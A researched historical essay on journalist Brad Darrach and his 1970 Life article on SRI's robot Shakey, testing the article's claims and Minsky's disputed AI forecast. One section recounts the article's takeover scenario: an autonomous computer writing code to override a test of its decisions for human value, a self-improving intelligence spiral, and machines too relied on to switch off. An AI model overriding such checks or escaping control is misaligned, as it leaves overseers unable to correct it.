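# Brad Darrach, the magazine writer behind Life's 1970 article "Meet Shaky"

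## Darrach's career at Time, Life and People

Brad Darrach (1921–1997) was an American journalist and film critic. For about half a century he wrote for the magazines of Time Inc., the New York publisher of Time, Life, People and Sports Illustrated, mostly about film stars. He is now mentioned mostly for "Meet Shaky", a November 1970 Life article about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. In it he quoted the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. In 1974 Darrach published a book on the chess champion Bobby Fischer. How far either work can be trusted depends a good deal on his working habits, most of which he picked up at Time.

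His full name was Henry Bradford Darrach Jr. He graduated from the University of Pennsylvania in 1942, worked at the Baltimore Sun and the Providence Journal, and joined Time Inc. in 1945, at about 24. When Time introduced him to readers in its weekly publisher's letter in October 1955, it described him as having had "only brief journalistic experience" before he arrived, so he must have learned nearly everything he knew about magazine writing there.

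Darrach became Time's principal film reviewer around 1953, judging by the magazine's statement in October 1955 that he had held the job for two years. Short accounts of his life usually call him the successor of James Agee, who began reviewing films for both Time and The Nation in 1942, according to *Let Us Now Praise James Agee*, an essay from the National Endowment for the Humanities. The poet W. H. Auden called Agee's column in The Nation "the most remarkable regular event in American journalism today" (quoted in Observations on Film Art, 2017). But Darrach did not take over from Agee directly. By 1953 Agee was a screenwriter and had already adapted *The African Queen* with John Huston.

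Darrach still had the job ten years later. In September 1963 Time reported that he was 42, looked younger, and complained that strangers expected him to be "a nasty, screwed-up Scrooge". He said he tried to find "meaning behind appearance" and so sometimes did an injustice to a film. The same issue carried his long cover story on world cinema, prompted by the first New York Film Festival. The story began with what the festival's hall at Lincoln Center lacked, including "boorish Moorish architecture" and chewing gum under the seats.

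### How Time produced an article

That cover story had no byline, and neither did anything else in the magazine. Time's writers often did not do the reporting for their stories. Correspondents in the bureaus sent reports, known as files, to New York, where a writer turned them into a story of the right length and editors reworked it.

The novelist John Gregory Dunne, a writer at Time from 1959 to 1964, said of the work in The New York Review of Books that "it was not journalism, but it was fun". He joined the business section unsure of the difference between a stock and a bond. His first piece was an obituary of an oilman he had never heard of until the day the man died. After that he wrote four or five stories a week. He and his colleagues would explain a French painter's brushstrokes in one issue and Malaysian finance in the next, "and few were ever the wiser".

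Dunne is partly joking, but the division of labour was real, and the magazine was open about it. Time's *Publisher's Letter, Jan. 21, 1957* (1957) describes the work of A. T. Baker, one of Darrach's fellow associate editors, who was then working on his 24th cover story in ten years. As a correspondent in London, Baker had done much of the reporting for other covers, including one on Audrey Hepburn, and back in New York he also edited several. One man might report, write and edit, but on any given story he did only one of these jobs. For Baker's cover on Grace Kelly, the main task was to capture the "cool, white-gloved elegance" of a new kind of star, which called for a stylist working from files.

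A writer who spends years working from other people's notes probably gets very good at making readers feel present at scenes he never saw. He learns to find one idea, such as meaning behind appearance, that connects a lot of material, and to express it without any sign of doubt. He likely gets less practice in asking where a fact came from, because correspondents supply the facts. Dunne remembered that one approved way to handle a doubtful fact was to add "reportedly", which he called a hedge in case the sentence was wrong. Because the articles were unsigned, an outsider could seldom tell whether a mistake was the correspondent's, the writer's or the editor's. Dunne thought the editors were the most likely to distort a story. He said that the managing editors did not trust what they did not control, and that Henry Luce, who ran the company, disbelieved his own correspondent's warnings from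 China in the late 1940s.

Film reviews were an exception, since the reviewer had to see the film. But in one of the letters on the 1963 cover story in Time's *The Bombing*, a man wrote that the magazine should have fired Darrach "the day he slept through The Horse Soldiers and killed off John Wayne". Wayne's character is alive at the end of that film. The remark is a joke from an annoyed moviegoer and only slim evidence about the review. Another correspondent in the same column called the cover story superb and asked for the names of the two actors on the cover, which Time had left out.

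### The Marilyn Monroe cover story

The best-documented example of Darrach's work within this system is the cover story on Marilyn Monroe in Time of May 14, 1956. The profile ran to 4,333 words, which was long for the magazine. Monroe was then making *Bus Stop*, after a year away from Hollywood during which she had studied acting in New York.

*Marilyn Monroe*, which Time later put online (2013), opens in a poor California household in the early 1930s. An old woman shrilly tells a foster child named Norma Jeane that she is wicked and had better be careful, "or you know where you'll go". The child goes to bed and dreams of walking naked through a church over the bodies of the congregation. Darrach then writes that the girl became Marilyn Monroe and the dream came true. The scene is an early example of reconstructed dialogue, which matters for his later work. In reconstructed dialogue, a writer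 prints a conversation as direct speech without having heard it, relying on what others told him. The old woman's words came from at least one person's memory and were printed in quotation marks more than twenty years after the scene took place.

Looking back in 2012, Time listed what readers had learned about Monroe in 1956. Her mother had broken down, and both her mother's parents had died in mental hospitals. A disturbed neighbour tried to smother her when she was two. She lived in more than a dozen foster homes, and scrubbed floors in one of them before she was five. A man she recalled as a friend of the family raped her when she was six. She had once attempted suicide, though she called the attempt "not a very serious" one. The 2012 article acknowledges that some of these memories may be exaggerated or invented. The 1956 text mostly presents them as fact, along with statements about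 her inner life ("panics, anxieties and hallucinations") that only Monroe could have supplied.

"My Romance with Marilyn Monroe", which Darrach published in People on July 2, 1984, describes a chaste ten-hour interview on Monroe's hotel bed during the filming of *Bus Stop*. By his account, she told him the whole story for the first time. "Sometimes she was racked with sobs; sometimes she choked on anger and disgust", he wrote, adding that he sometimes had tears in his own eyes.

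Time's own account is hard to reconcile with that scene. In it, Monroe told her story to Ezra Goodman, the magazine's Hollywood correspondent, who wrote it up, and the editors then had Darrach redo the piece. The publisher had also promoted Goodman's work at the time, boasting in *Publisher's Letter, May 14, 1956* of 33 reporters in 26 cities and of the 65 notebooks Goodman filled.

Goodman also left a bitter account, devoting a full chapter of *The fifty-year decline and fall of Hollywood* to the Monroe cover (Goodman, 1961). Kirkus Reviews (1960) described the book as largely a harsh attack on press agents, reviewers, gossip columnists and producers, and *He worked for Time; that can do things to a man*, an essay in Bright Lights Film Journal, found it mostly "overwritten payback, bile, and gossip". Goodman had a grudge, but he printed his rejected draft in full, which is very strong evidence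 of who wrote what. The Bright Lights essay describes the draft as a sarcastic portrait of a tedious diva. Time rejected it for something friendlier to Monroe and to Hollywood, so the published prose was Darrach's.

The interview is harder to settle, but Goodman's complaints support Darrach's account a little. The draft reflected Goodman's frustration at what Bright Lights Film Journal calls the "endless stiff-arming" he got from Monroe and everyone around her. That doesn't sound as if she had just confided in him. The 65 notebooks don't show that she had, either. In the 2012 article, Goodman fills them as Monroe talks, but according to the 1956 letter he used one for each person he interviewed, so only one was for Monroe. Perhaps the editors lacked a sympathetic story and sent Darrach to interview her himself. That would be unusual for Time, but it would explain both men's accounts. Still,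 the only evidence for the ten hours on the bed is Darrach's own article, which appeared 28 years after the event and 22 years after Monroe's death.

His claim to have been first is also overstated. The columnist Walter Winchell had said beforehand that he couldn't imagine Time finding anything about Monroe that people hadn't already read, and he was at least partly right. In 1955 the fan magazine Modern Screen had reported that Monroe was born in a charity ward, that eleven different foster parents had brought her up, and that her mother was living in a nursing home at Monroe's expense. The foster homes, which come first in Darrach's 1984 list of what she revealed to him, had therefore already been reported, but the violence may well have been new.

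### Signed work for Life, Playboy and People

At Life, Time's picture-heavy sister magazine, Darrach got a byline and could do his own reporting, as he did for the Shakey article. But he still answered to editors. Joan Didion wrote a column for Life around 1970 and gave it up after nine instalments. Her husband, Dunne, compared writing for the magazine's editors to "being nibbled to death by ducks" in The New York Review of Books. A signed Life article was more nearly one person's work than a Time cover story was, but editors may still have changed some of the writer's sentences.

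Life stopped weekly publication in December 1972. The Christian Science Monitor's *Life magazine goes to another kind of party* recalls how the managing editor, Ralph Graves, told the staff. Darrach was already selling work elsewhere by then. Playboy published his long article on Hollywood in June 1972 and his report on the Fischer match a year later. He became a regular contributor to People when Time Inc. started it in 1974, and he returned to Life after it was revived as a monthly.

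Darrach was with his subjects when he reported his signed pieces, as Time writers rarely were. In July 1974 he rode with the actor Walter Matthau toward a racetrack at 80 miles an hour in a bronze Mercedes while Matthau explained "primly" that he disapproved of gambling. The quotation is presumably accurate, because Darrach was there to hear it. He almost always described how people in his articles spoke, and here he chose "primly" and, for the chuckle that follows, "wickedly."

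Darrach's longest interview was with the comedian and director Mel Brooks, for Playboy in February 1975. It is in question-and-answer form, so his own prose is mostly confined to the introduction, which moves from a Spanish proverb about how the rich laugh to the comedy of the Depression. The interview won Playboy's award for non-fiction, and Gene Shalit reprinted it in his humour anthology *Laughing Matters*. Darrach, who was freelancing, had written about Brooks for People two months earlier. He also wrote the script for the 1979 science film *The Search for Solutions*.

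Colleagues and anthologists prized Darrach's style. Of Elvis Presley he wrote: "The hair was a Vaseline cathedral, the mouth a touchingly uncertain sneer of allure." He called the comedian Jackie Gleason "a fire hose of libido and a Niagara of comic invention", at the end of a sentence that had already described his eating as gargantuan and his drinking as oceanic. Darrach turned a body part or an appetite into an enormous object, made the next one bigger, and added alliteration. The method works best on performers, who already exaggerate themselves. He also knew it was a routine. His 1979 People profile of Miss Piggy opens like a profile of a starlet, with a smouldering-eyed blonde on lavender satin sheets, and then mentions her "sensuous snout".

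Some of it is old Time habit. Dunne illustrates the magazine's style with the opening "Shortly after two o'clock one day last week", which makes stale news feel like a story. More than thirty years after the Monroe cover, Darrach (1989) began *The Rest is Silence*, his People obituary of Laurence Olivier, with "An old man died in his sleep one day last week". He then compared the death to a continent sinking into the sea. The reader learns when and how quietly the man died, and how great the loss was, before learning his name. This style makes Darrach's sentences sound equally certain whether he had watched something happen, heard about it from one person or inferred it himself. That doesn't make the facts wrong, but a reader who wants to know how he got them has to look outside the article.

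Time reprinted Darrach's profile of Frank Sinatra in its 2008 anthology, *85 Years of Great Writing*, this time under his name. J. Lovinger wrote his obituary, "Farewell to a Writer's Writer", in Life in December 1997. This was almost certainly Jay Lovinger, whom The Stacks Reader's *The Man Behind the Curtain* describes as an editor who brought out other people's talent.

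## How Darrach reported and wrote "Meet Shaky"

Darrach's years at Time don't explain why Life sent him to a robotics laboratory, and no known account names the editor who assigned him the story. Ralph Graves, Life's managing editor, used his note in that issue to defend the cover story on co-ed dormitories. Life had already run a long special on computers in 1967. Graham-Cumming (2026), in *The eerie interface of man and machine (Life Magazine, October 1967)*, reproduces it, and its last part opens with the question of whether anyone could teach a machine to think. Afflictor's *Compact Consumer Computers Have Quietly Entered The Household* reprints the start of a 1970 Life feature on home computers by Michael Shamberg, a guerrilla filmmaker. If the editors gave that story to a filmmaker, they probably didn't find it odd to give another computer story to a film critic.

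Shakey had already received press coverage before Darrach's article appeared in 1970. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* mentions a New York Times article of April 10, 1968, on Shakey and two other robot projects, at MIT and Stanford University, and a picture of Shakey in National Geographic in the same month as Darrach's article. Peter Hart, who worked on the robot, recalls in Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), *Shakey*, that the team welcomed virtually any visitor who was interested. Visitors included a general who asked whether the team could mount a 36-inch blade on the robot, and a teacher who assumed it was a hobby and asked the team what their real jobs were.

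### Whom Darrach interviewed

Life published Darrach's *Meet Shaky, the first electronic person* on November 20, 1970. The article runs to well over 3,000 words and is the main evidence of how he reported it.

Darrach begins at SRI, where an unnamed "young scientist" types an instruction to push a block off a platform. Shakey rolls down a corridor, looks into one room after another, finds the platform in the fourth, pushes a ramp against it, drives up and nudges the block off. Photographs of the same task on *1967*, a page about Shakey at the website Cyberneticzoo, are dated October 7, 1969, so the team had set it up at least a year before the article came out. Darrach names the three men who had led the project, Charles Rosen, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, and reports their view that Shakey could do far more sophisticated things, but he quotes no one at SRI by name.

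At Project MAC, the computing research project at MIT, he interviewed Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. He quotes Papert once, saying that it takes a page of instructions to tell a machine that Mary didn't have her little lamb for lunch. He quotes Minsky nine times, including the three-to-eight-year forecast. The date of the Minsky interview is unclear. Darrach writes that "this fall" the two men began a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, so he was still adding material in the autumn of 1970. Yet he gives Minsky's age as 42, and Minsky had turned 43 in August. Perhaps Darrach saw him in the summer and updated the piece later, or perhaps he got the age wrong.

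Darrach includes several other researchers without describing a scene with them. He quotes Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon, who worries that people freed from work might succumb to "the diseases of leisure". Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, explains how he came to want a computer that writes its own programs. Peter Ossorio, whom Darrach introduces as a philosopher at the University of Colorado, argues that computers have free will. Darrach doesn't indicate whether he met these men, telephoned them or took their words from print.

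Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychoanalyst, had programmed a computer with conflicting beliefs about loving and hating its father, and had written a second program to act as its psychiatrist. Darrach doesn't quote Colby, only an assistant of his who jokes about computer orgasm. He doesn't quote John Loehlin, a psychologist at the University of Texas, either, but he describes Loehlin's program, Aldous, in which love, fear and anger produce signals of approach, withdrawal and attack.

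The article closes with a conversation with Ross Quillian, who worked on how computers could store the meanings of words. Darrach mentions a house full of dogs and children, which suggests he visited. By his own account, then, he was present for the most important scenes, at SRI, with Minsky and with Quillian. Those scenes are better sourced than the opening of his Monroe cover story, which reconstructs dialogue from the 1930s.

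### A profile of a machine

Darrach introduces Shakey by its looks, as he would have introduced an actor. He compares it to an ice-cream wagon in need of paint, with a "junk-sculpture gargoyle" on top. A young SRI scientist then presents it as "the first electronic person", and Darrach looks for a twinkle in the man's eye and finds none. SRI now credits that phrase to Life, as does the technology reporter John Markoff (2015) in *The Transhuman Condition*. Darrach didn't name the scientist, so his article is the only evidence that the phrase came from SRI.

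Darrach calls Shakey "it" for the first two sentences, until the scientist introduces the machine by name, and "he" from then on. According to a caption, the scientists offhandedly used "he" too, and one of them said they had discussed making a female Shakey but had enough problems already. So Darrach didn't invent the usage, or at least not alone. Other journalists didn't use "he". In an unsigned caption from the period on the *1967* page, possibly National Geographic's, Shakey is "a man-high mechanism" and "it" gropes its way through a maze.

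Darrach never uses the word "robot" in the article, having found a more exciting word in "person". Researchers also avoided "robot", but because they wanted a duller term. Electronics (1967) reported that Minsky generally avoided the word because it sounded like science fiction, and preferred "visually controlled manipulator" for his own machine. The SRI team at first called theirs an "automaton", and Hart suspects they had the same worry.

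To make the person convincing, Darrach sorts the machine's circuits into five human faculties: sensation, reason, language, memory and ego. Sensation covers the camera, the range finder, the touch-sensitive antennae and the process that finds edges between light and dark areas. Reason is the set of circuits that works out what to do, which Darrach traces back to programs that played checkers and chess. Language is a vocabulary of about 100 written English words, which the computer turns into a code and then into formulas. Memory stores what the other faculties need. The ego starts and stops the other faculties and sends instructions to the six motors.

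Hart describes the software the team was writing around then quite differently, as a stack of layers. Simple commands such as rolling and turning are at the bottom, followed by routines for tasks like getting through a door, then a planner. At the top, an executive program checks whether the plan is working and repairs it if not. The executive roughly corresponds to what Darrach calls the ego. His scheme gives readers with no technical knowledge a usable picture of how the parts work together, but a reader who accepts that a machine has an ego has already gone a long way towards accepting that it has a mind.

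Darrach portrays Shakey as a child. He writes that pushing the block off the platform would tax "a lively 4-year-old" and that computers are "still in nursery school" when it comes to ordinary language, and he describes what Shakey will need "as Shaky grows". He also presents the researchers as Shakey's parents or guardians, and by the last page he is judging them in that role.

Darrach tells the story largely through his own reactions. When Shakey pauses before the platform, he thinks its wheels are too small to get up, then gets gooseflesh when he realizes that Shakey "is thinking the same thing I am thinking". When he hears Minsky's forecast, he smiles nervously and suspects that he has fallen for a clever piece of science fiction. An SRI scientist says that the back of your neck prickles if you move the platform and Shakey comes hunting for it. By the end Darrach is "confused, concerned".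 Hardly any of this is evidence about Shakey, but it makes it easier for readers to be frightened by an object that looks like an ice-cream wagon.

### The warnings, step by step

The warnings rest on the idea of a computer that programs itself. Lederberg and his colleague Edward Feigenbaum were using a computer to solve chemistry problems, and writing a new program for each one slowed them down. Darrach partly quotes and partly paraphrases Lederberg's solution, which was to give the computer general rules for writing programs. He reports that Lederberg was convinced this would work in any field fairly soon. Darrach then quotes Ossorio, who argues that anything that does one thing after another has more options than it can use, so it must choose, and calls that free will. Darrach doesn't raise the objection that, by this standard, a very simple program has free will.

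Darrach then turns to people's dependence on computers, writing mostly in his own voice. He lists what would break down at once if somebody disconnected the computers of 1970, including the telephone and power grids, the airlines and the distribution of food. He cites unnamed experts who believe that planners will gradually hand computers nearly complete control of the national economy, and unnamed scientists who expect diplomats to defer to computer simulations of the Soviet state. He gives no source for his claim that the Pentagon "may well be forced" to let machines direct military policy for the sake of speed and cost.

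Darrach asks what guarantee there is that such machines will consider human interests. He paraphrases Minsky as replying that there is none unless people provide it, and that this will be hard because people can't guarantee that their own decisions serve their interests. Darrach then writes, without quoting anyone, that programmers could make a supercomputer test its important decisions for their value to human beings, but that an autonomous computer could "presumably" write a program that countermanded the test. This would not require malice, only "computer creativity overcoming external restraints".

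This is the most original passage in the article and the hardest to attribute. It comes directly after Minsky's reply and may be his reasoning, but "presumably" sounds like Darrach working it out for himself. The heading on that page has a closing quotation mark after the words about malice, as if somebody had said them, but nobody says them in the text.

Darrach attributes the next step, in paraphrase, to "the men at Project MAC". A computer that can program computers will lead to one that can design a computer more intelligent than itself, which can then do the same, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good had published much the same argument in 1965. Darrach then quotes Minsky as saying, "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control." Darrach adds, without giving a source, that people already found the larger computers difficult to monitor.

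Darrach then asks why people couldn't just unplug the computer. He quotes Minsky as saying that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defences would be like cutting off the country's food supply. Minsky adds that the Russians were only about three years behind and would have an undefended America at their mercy. His answer relies on the earlier point about dependence. People could still switch the computer off without it resisting, but the country would depend on it too much for them to do so.

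Darrach leads up to the remark about pets by paraphrasing Minsky and Papert as wanting the problem of control solved before computers run anything essential to society's survival. He then warns in his own voice that a computer in charge of the economy or nuclear defences might put its efficiency ahead of its ethical obligation and destroy the social order, or mankind. Next he quotes Minsky: "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back." Minsky adds that people would survive at the machines' sufferance, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

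In Life, then, becoming pets is the lucky outcome after a specific failure. Markoff's later version omits that condition. In it, Minsky "is said to have" made the remark when asked about the significance of artificial intelligence's arrival, and "they might decide to keep us" becomes "they'll keep us". These changes make the remark sound like a prediction about artificial intelligence in general.

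Minsky is the only person Darrach quotes directly on computers getting out of control. The plural "men at Project MAC" makes the worry look widely shared, and it may have been, but the only quotation from Papert is about a lamb. Darrach also doesn't describe Minsky's tone for the pets remark, writing only "says Minsky". He describes Minsky's manner twice elsewhere: Minsky gave the forecast with "quiet certitude", and was smiling when he called the brain a computer made of meat. It would help to know his tone for the pets remark too. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to exploit Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances", and to use one only if Minsky said it three times.

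### Sceptics, researchers and the Pentagon

Darrach does report doubts. He took Minsky's forecast to other people in artificial intelligence. Many thought it wishful and said they would need 15 years, though all agreed that such a machine would come. Darrach also acknowledges that computers translated badly, had trouble telling spoken words from noise, and couldn't learn by reading a book.

Darrach gives much less room to those who rejected the whole idea of computer autonomy. "Many computer scientists", he writes, thought it "a lot of cybernetic hoopla". He doesn't name them or give their reasons. He explains their view by saying that most were engineers preoccupied with the mechanical operations of hardware, which could just as well be a reason to listen to them. A second group doubted that circuits would ever match the finer workings of the mind, but expected computers to become autonomous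 and to have an immense effect on society. Darrach could have found a sceptic willing to argue in public, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Hart mentions. Dreyfus held that artificial intelligence was impossible in principle, but he doesn't appear in the article.

Hart places Darrach at the other extreme, among those who feared that machines might take over the world, and writes that he "seemed to hyperventilate a bit". The phrase "the fascinating and fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own" in the article's subtitle supports Hart's view. Darrach's stated views are more mixed. He asserts flatly that Shakey's computer "demonstrates that machines can think", relying on definitions of thinking such as "exercising the powers of judgment", but says that he could neither affirm nor deny the warnings.

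He is much surer about the people. He decides that Minsky has "lived too long in a subtle tangle of ideas and circuits", but he finds such men admirable, even heroic, because they are haunted by what they have done, which he says he can tell from their eyes. The "lesser figures" depress him because they work on tiny riddles of circuitry and never wonder what effect these might have on the world. He doesn't name any of these men either, so a reader can't tell whether he means anyone at SRI.

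Darrach then turns to the Pentagon, which was paying for most of the research. His only evidence against its officials is Minsky's statement that he had warned them repeatedly and they didn't seem to understand. Darrach quotes no official in reply. Hart recounts that SRI originally proposed Shakey's project to develop automata for military reconnaissance. Darrach missed or left out this fact, which would have helped his case. In the article, Shakey's imagined future is collecting rocks on the moon, but Darrach still pictures it "growing up in the care of these careless people".

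Darrach takes this worry to Quillian, hoping to be cheered up. Quillian hopes that people and the machines can work together without conflict, but says that if he has to choose sides, he knows what his choice will be: "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise." Darrach prints no reply. The sentence alone doesn't commit Quillian to the machines, since people are intelligent life too, but Darrach makes it chilling by how he sets it up. He has just called Quillian one of the best-balanced men in the field. He also began the article by searching another scientist's eye for a joke, and here he describes Quillian looking him "straight in the eye" as he speaks.

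## How accurate the Life article was

Several of Shakey's builders later described in detail what the robot could do, and some also said what they thought of Darrach. Their accounts are enough to check most of what he wrote about SRI. The forecast he attributed to Minsky is harder to check, because Minsky denied making it and no reply from Darrach is known.

### What the SRI team had built

Shakey was an electronics rack on wheels. Peter Hart explains in Kuipers and colleagues that the team kept the mechanics simple by giving it no arm, and mounted its sensors, mainly a television camera and a home-made laser range finder, on top. Whisker-like feelers detected bumps. A radio link connected the robot to the computer that controlled it, at first an SDS 940 and from 1970 a more powerful PDP-10. Nilsson (2010) says in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* that Shakey got its name from the way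 it shook when it stopped abruptly.

The team also built surroundings that the robot could cope with. Half a dozen rooms held a few large blocks, and the walls were low enough for people to see over. The floor and walls were both light, so the team put a dark baseboard between them to make the boundary visible to the camera. They painted the blocks red, which looked dark to the camera and light to the infrared laser.

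The computer kept a map of all this, along with nearly 200 logical statements, such as which doorway joined which two rooms. To get Shakey around obstacles, it planned a route using A*, a search method that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael had invented for the project. For each point where the robot might turn, A* adds the distance travelled so far to the straight-line distance still to go, then explores the point with the lowest total first. The remaining route can't be shorter than a straight line, so the estimate is never too high, and Hart saw that this was enough to guarantee the shortest path. Darrach doesn't mention A*, though it was probably the project's most useful result by 1970, and programs that work out driving directions still use versions of it.

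Shakey tracked its position by counting wheel revolutions. The errors added up, so it occasionally used its camera to find a landmark, such as the corner of a room, and corrected its estimated position from the line of the baseboards. The young scientist's explanation in Life that Shakey "guides himself by watching the baseboards" is roughly right.

### Did Darrach see Shakey push the block?

The task that opens the article was real. L. Stephen Coles, a researcher on the project, based it on a well-known puzzle in which a monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb on it to reach them. Coles had written a program that turned simple English commands into logical statements, and he gave Shakey the order in English. Nilsson, citing an SRI report of November 1969, writes that Shakey carried it out, and the steps were the same as those in Life.

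Raphael said that Darrach never saw any of it. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old forecasts about artificial intelligence for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, quotes his account from *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck's history of the field. Raphael said he had spent a lot of time with Darrach, whose sincerity and interest had completely taken the team in. Darrach then wrote "as if he'd seen many things he never saw", including Shakey hurrying from office to office. According to Raphael, the team was changing computer systems the whole time Darrach was there and "never demonstrated anything for him". He also said many of the direct quotations "were imaginary or completely out of context".

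This serious charge rests on one man's memory, but other evidence supports it. Hart also dates the change of computers to 1970 and recalls that the team began rewriting much of the software around then. According to the *1967* page's summary of Raphael's 1976 book, the team finished the first version of Shakey late in 1969 and the second by the end of 1971, replacing practically everything except the vehicle. Life published the article between those dates. The date of Darrach's visit is unknown, but if he came early in 1970, he could have seen the first version running.

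Darrach's account of Shakey's speed also casts doubt on his accuracy. He describes the robot rolling down the corridor at about four miles an hour (6.4 kilometres an hour) while he and the scientist hurry to keep up. In Kuipers and colleagues, Edward Feigenbaum estimates that Shakey probably never covered one kilometre during the whole project. At Darrach's speed, it would have covered that distance in a little over nine minutes. Feigenbaum was guessing, and he worked at Stanford rather than on Shakey. But even if his estimate is ten times too low, Shakey would have driven for only about an hour and a half in total at that speed. The Stanford Cart, another experimental vehicle of the period, managed about 0.8 miles an hour when following a white line on a road.

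The article also describes Shakey searching from door to door for a platform. Shakey's computer already had a map of the rooms, so the robot would not normally have searched that way, although it did use its camera to locate an object more precisely when it had only a rough position. The rooms were also a low-walled test area, and Raphael specifically denied the trip down the hall. Daniel Crevier goes further in his 1993 history *AI*, saying that Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors" (quoted by Muehlhauser).

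Darrach also writes that Shakey stared at the platform for only about five seconds before turning to look for the ramp. Nilsson writes that the 1970 planning program, running on the new computer, took around two minutes to produce a plan of about six actions. The ramp task needs fewer actions, so the plan might have come faster, but anyone watching would probably still have remembered the wait. An earlier planner could manage only two or three steps before it ran out of memory.

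Raphael is probably right. Darrach most likely learned about Coles's experiment from photographs, a report or somebody's description, and wrote it up as if he had been there. He had done much the same at Time for years, working from correspondents' files, but Time's writers didn't put themselves in the scene. In Life, Darrach wrote that he followed Shakey down the corridor and got gooseflesh. If there was no demonstration, he invented both. The article's only other witness was an unnamed young scientist, so nobody could ask that person to confirm the account.

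### Other claims about Shakey

Darrach writes that with "a few equations" the team could have taught Shakey to recognize a familiar human face. But according to a 1971 SRI report that Nilsson quotes, Shakey's vision programs frequently merged two walls meeting at a corner into one region, and shadows and reflections could look like obstacles. Nilsson calls Shakey's vision "really quite primitive", even in rooms the team had designed to make seeing easy. Carnegie Mellon University's *SRI's Shakey* notes that Shakey could locate large block-shaped objects, "alas unreliably". Hart recalls that the team had planned to use existing vision programs but found that hardly any existed.

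The claim that Shakey would go after a platform if somebody moved it is better supported. The team was writing programs that kept trying after a failure. If a box slipped off Shakey's pushing bar, contact sensors registered the loss, and the robot repositioned itself and pushed again. In a later experiment, the researchers put an unexpected obstacle in Shakey's way, and it took a different route to the room where it had to push a box. But according to another SRI report, the typical robot project of the time assumed that the robot was the "only agent of change" in its surroundings and that "even time stands still until the robot moves". A person moving the platform breaks that assumption. Life attributes the remark about being "hunted by an intelligent machine" to another unnamed SRI scientist. He may have been joking or describing what the team hoped for, or the remark may be one of Raphael's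 imaginary quotations.

Darrach also says that with very little change Shakey could already work in warehouses, libraries and assembly lines. It had no arm, so it could not have taken a book off a shelf. He writes that, with the right devices, Shakey could travel on the moon for months "without a single beep of direction from the earth". But its computer was far too big for the vehicle to carry, so the robot would have needed constant signals from the earth unless somebody shrank the computer or sent it to the moon too. Muehlhauser fairly calls the passage "an absurd exaggeration".

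Some of the exaggeration began at SRI, though. The proposal that won the project its funding, reproduced on the *1967* page, sets a long-range goal for 1970 to 1980 of machines that could gather and transmit information "in a hostile environment". A reporter who heard the project's leaders talk in those terms might well have thought of the moon, but Darrach should have distinguished what they hoped to build from what they had already built.

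The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong. Darrach credits "a mathematician named Ronald Turing" with discovering that a computer can process any kind of information. His date for the discovery, 33 years earlier, is about right. The wrong name and the misspelling of "Shakey" suggest that nobody who knew the field read the article before Life printed it.

Parts of the article are accurate. On the whole, Darrach is more reliable when he explains how something works than when he reports what he saw it do. His accounts of how the computer found edges between light and dark areas and how it turned English into formulas agree with the builders' descriptions. Shakey could also turn its head, as it does in the article. Darrach called the robot "a historic achievement", and historians of the field came to agree. Hart describes it as the first mobile, intelligent robot, and when the Computer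 History Museum in California opened its permanent exhibition in 2011, it chose Shakey as the main exhibit for artificial intelligence and robotics.

### The Minsky forecast

In the forecast as Darrach printed it, a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would arrive "in from three to eight years". It would understand Shakespeare and jokes, grease a car, get into fights and "play office politics". It would then begin to educate itself and reach genius level in a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable".

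Counting from 1970, the machine was due between 1973 and 1978. No one had built it by then, or by 1985, the end of the 15 years that Darrach says other researchers commonly asked for.

Muehlhauser collected three reports that Minsky said the quotation was false. McCorduck writes that Minsky was so angry that he wrote "a long rebuttal and denial" of the quotations in the article. Crevier writes that Minsky "vehemently denied" the forecast when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview in a 1997 book edited by David Stork, Minsky himself said the quotation was "made up".

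All three reports probably go back to Minsky, so they are little more than one denial. The letter would be better evidence, because it would show which quotations he rejected and whether he offered a correct version. Muehlhauser asked in 2016 whether anyone still had a copy, and no published copy is known. It is also unclear whether Minsky sent the letter to Life or whether the magazine printed it.

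Still, the timing supports Minsky's account. If he protested as soon as the article appeared, he was not trying to escape a deadline he had already missed. But he could have had another motive. The article also quotes him complaining about the Pentagon, his field's main source of money, and that would have been awkward for him in a magazine with millions of readers, whether or not he said it.

The forecast is also much bolder than anything Minsky is known to have published. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. In a 1967 book he wrote that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, which would put the date in the 1990s. A 1970 forecast of three to eight years doesn't strictly contradict this, because 1975 is also within a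 generation of 1967, but Minsky would have had to make his estimate about two decades earlier in the space of three years.

Minsky's later account of his own views isn't reliable either. He said in the 1997 interview that around 1970 he had believed in "realism". He illustrated this with a remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no report of Minsky quoting the remark before 1981, and nothing similar from McCarthy before 1977. Someone who expected to wait up to four hundred years would hardly have written the sentence in the 1967 book.

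A 1961 panel discussion suggests how the quotation might have come about. Minsky said that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could perhaps be as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, but he began the sentence with "Although I doubt it". A reporter who left out those four words would have had a sensational forecast and could truthfully have said that Minsky spoke the rest. Horgan's source, who warned him about Minsky's outrageous remarks, evidently knew this risk. Perhaps Minsky told Darrach that three to eight years was possible if everything went well, and Darrach left out the "if" and added the "quiet certitude". That would make it one of the quotations that Raphael said were taken out of context. Darrach could also have invented the quotation, which is not far-fetched if Raphael is right about the scene at SRI. But it seems more likely that he exaggerated something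 Minsky really said.

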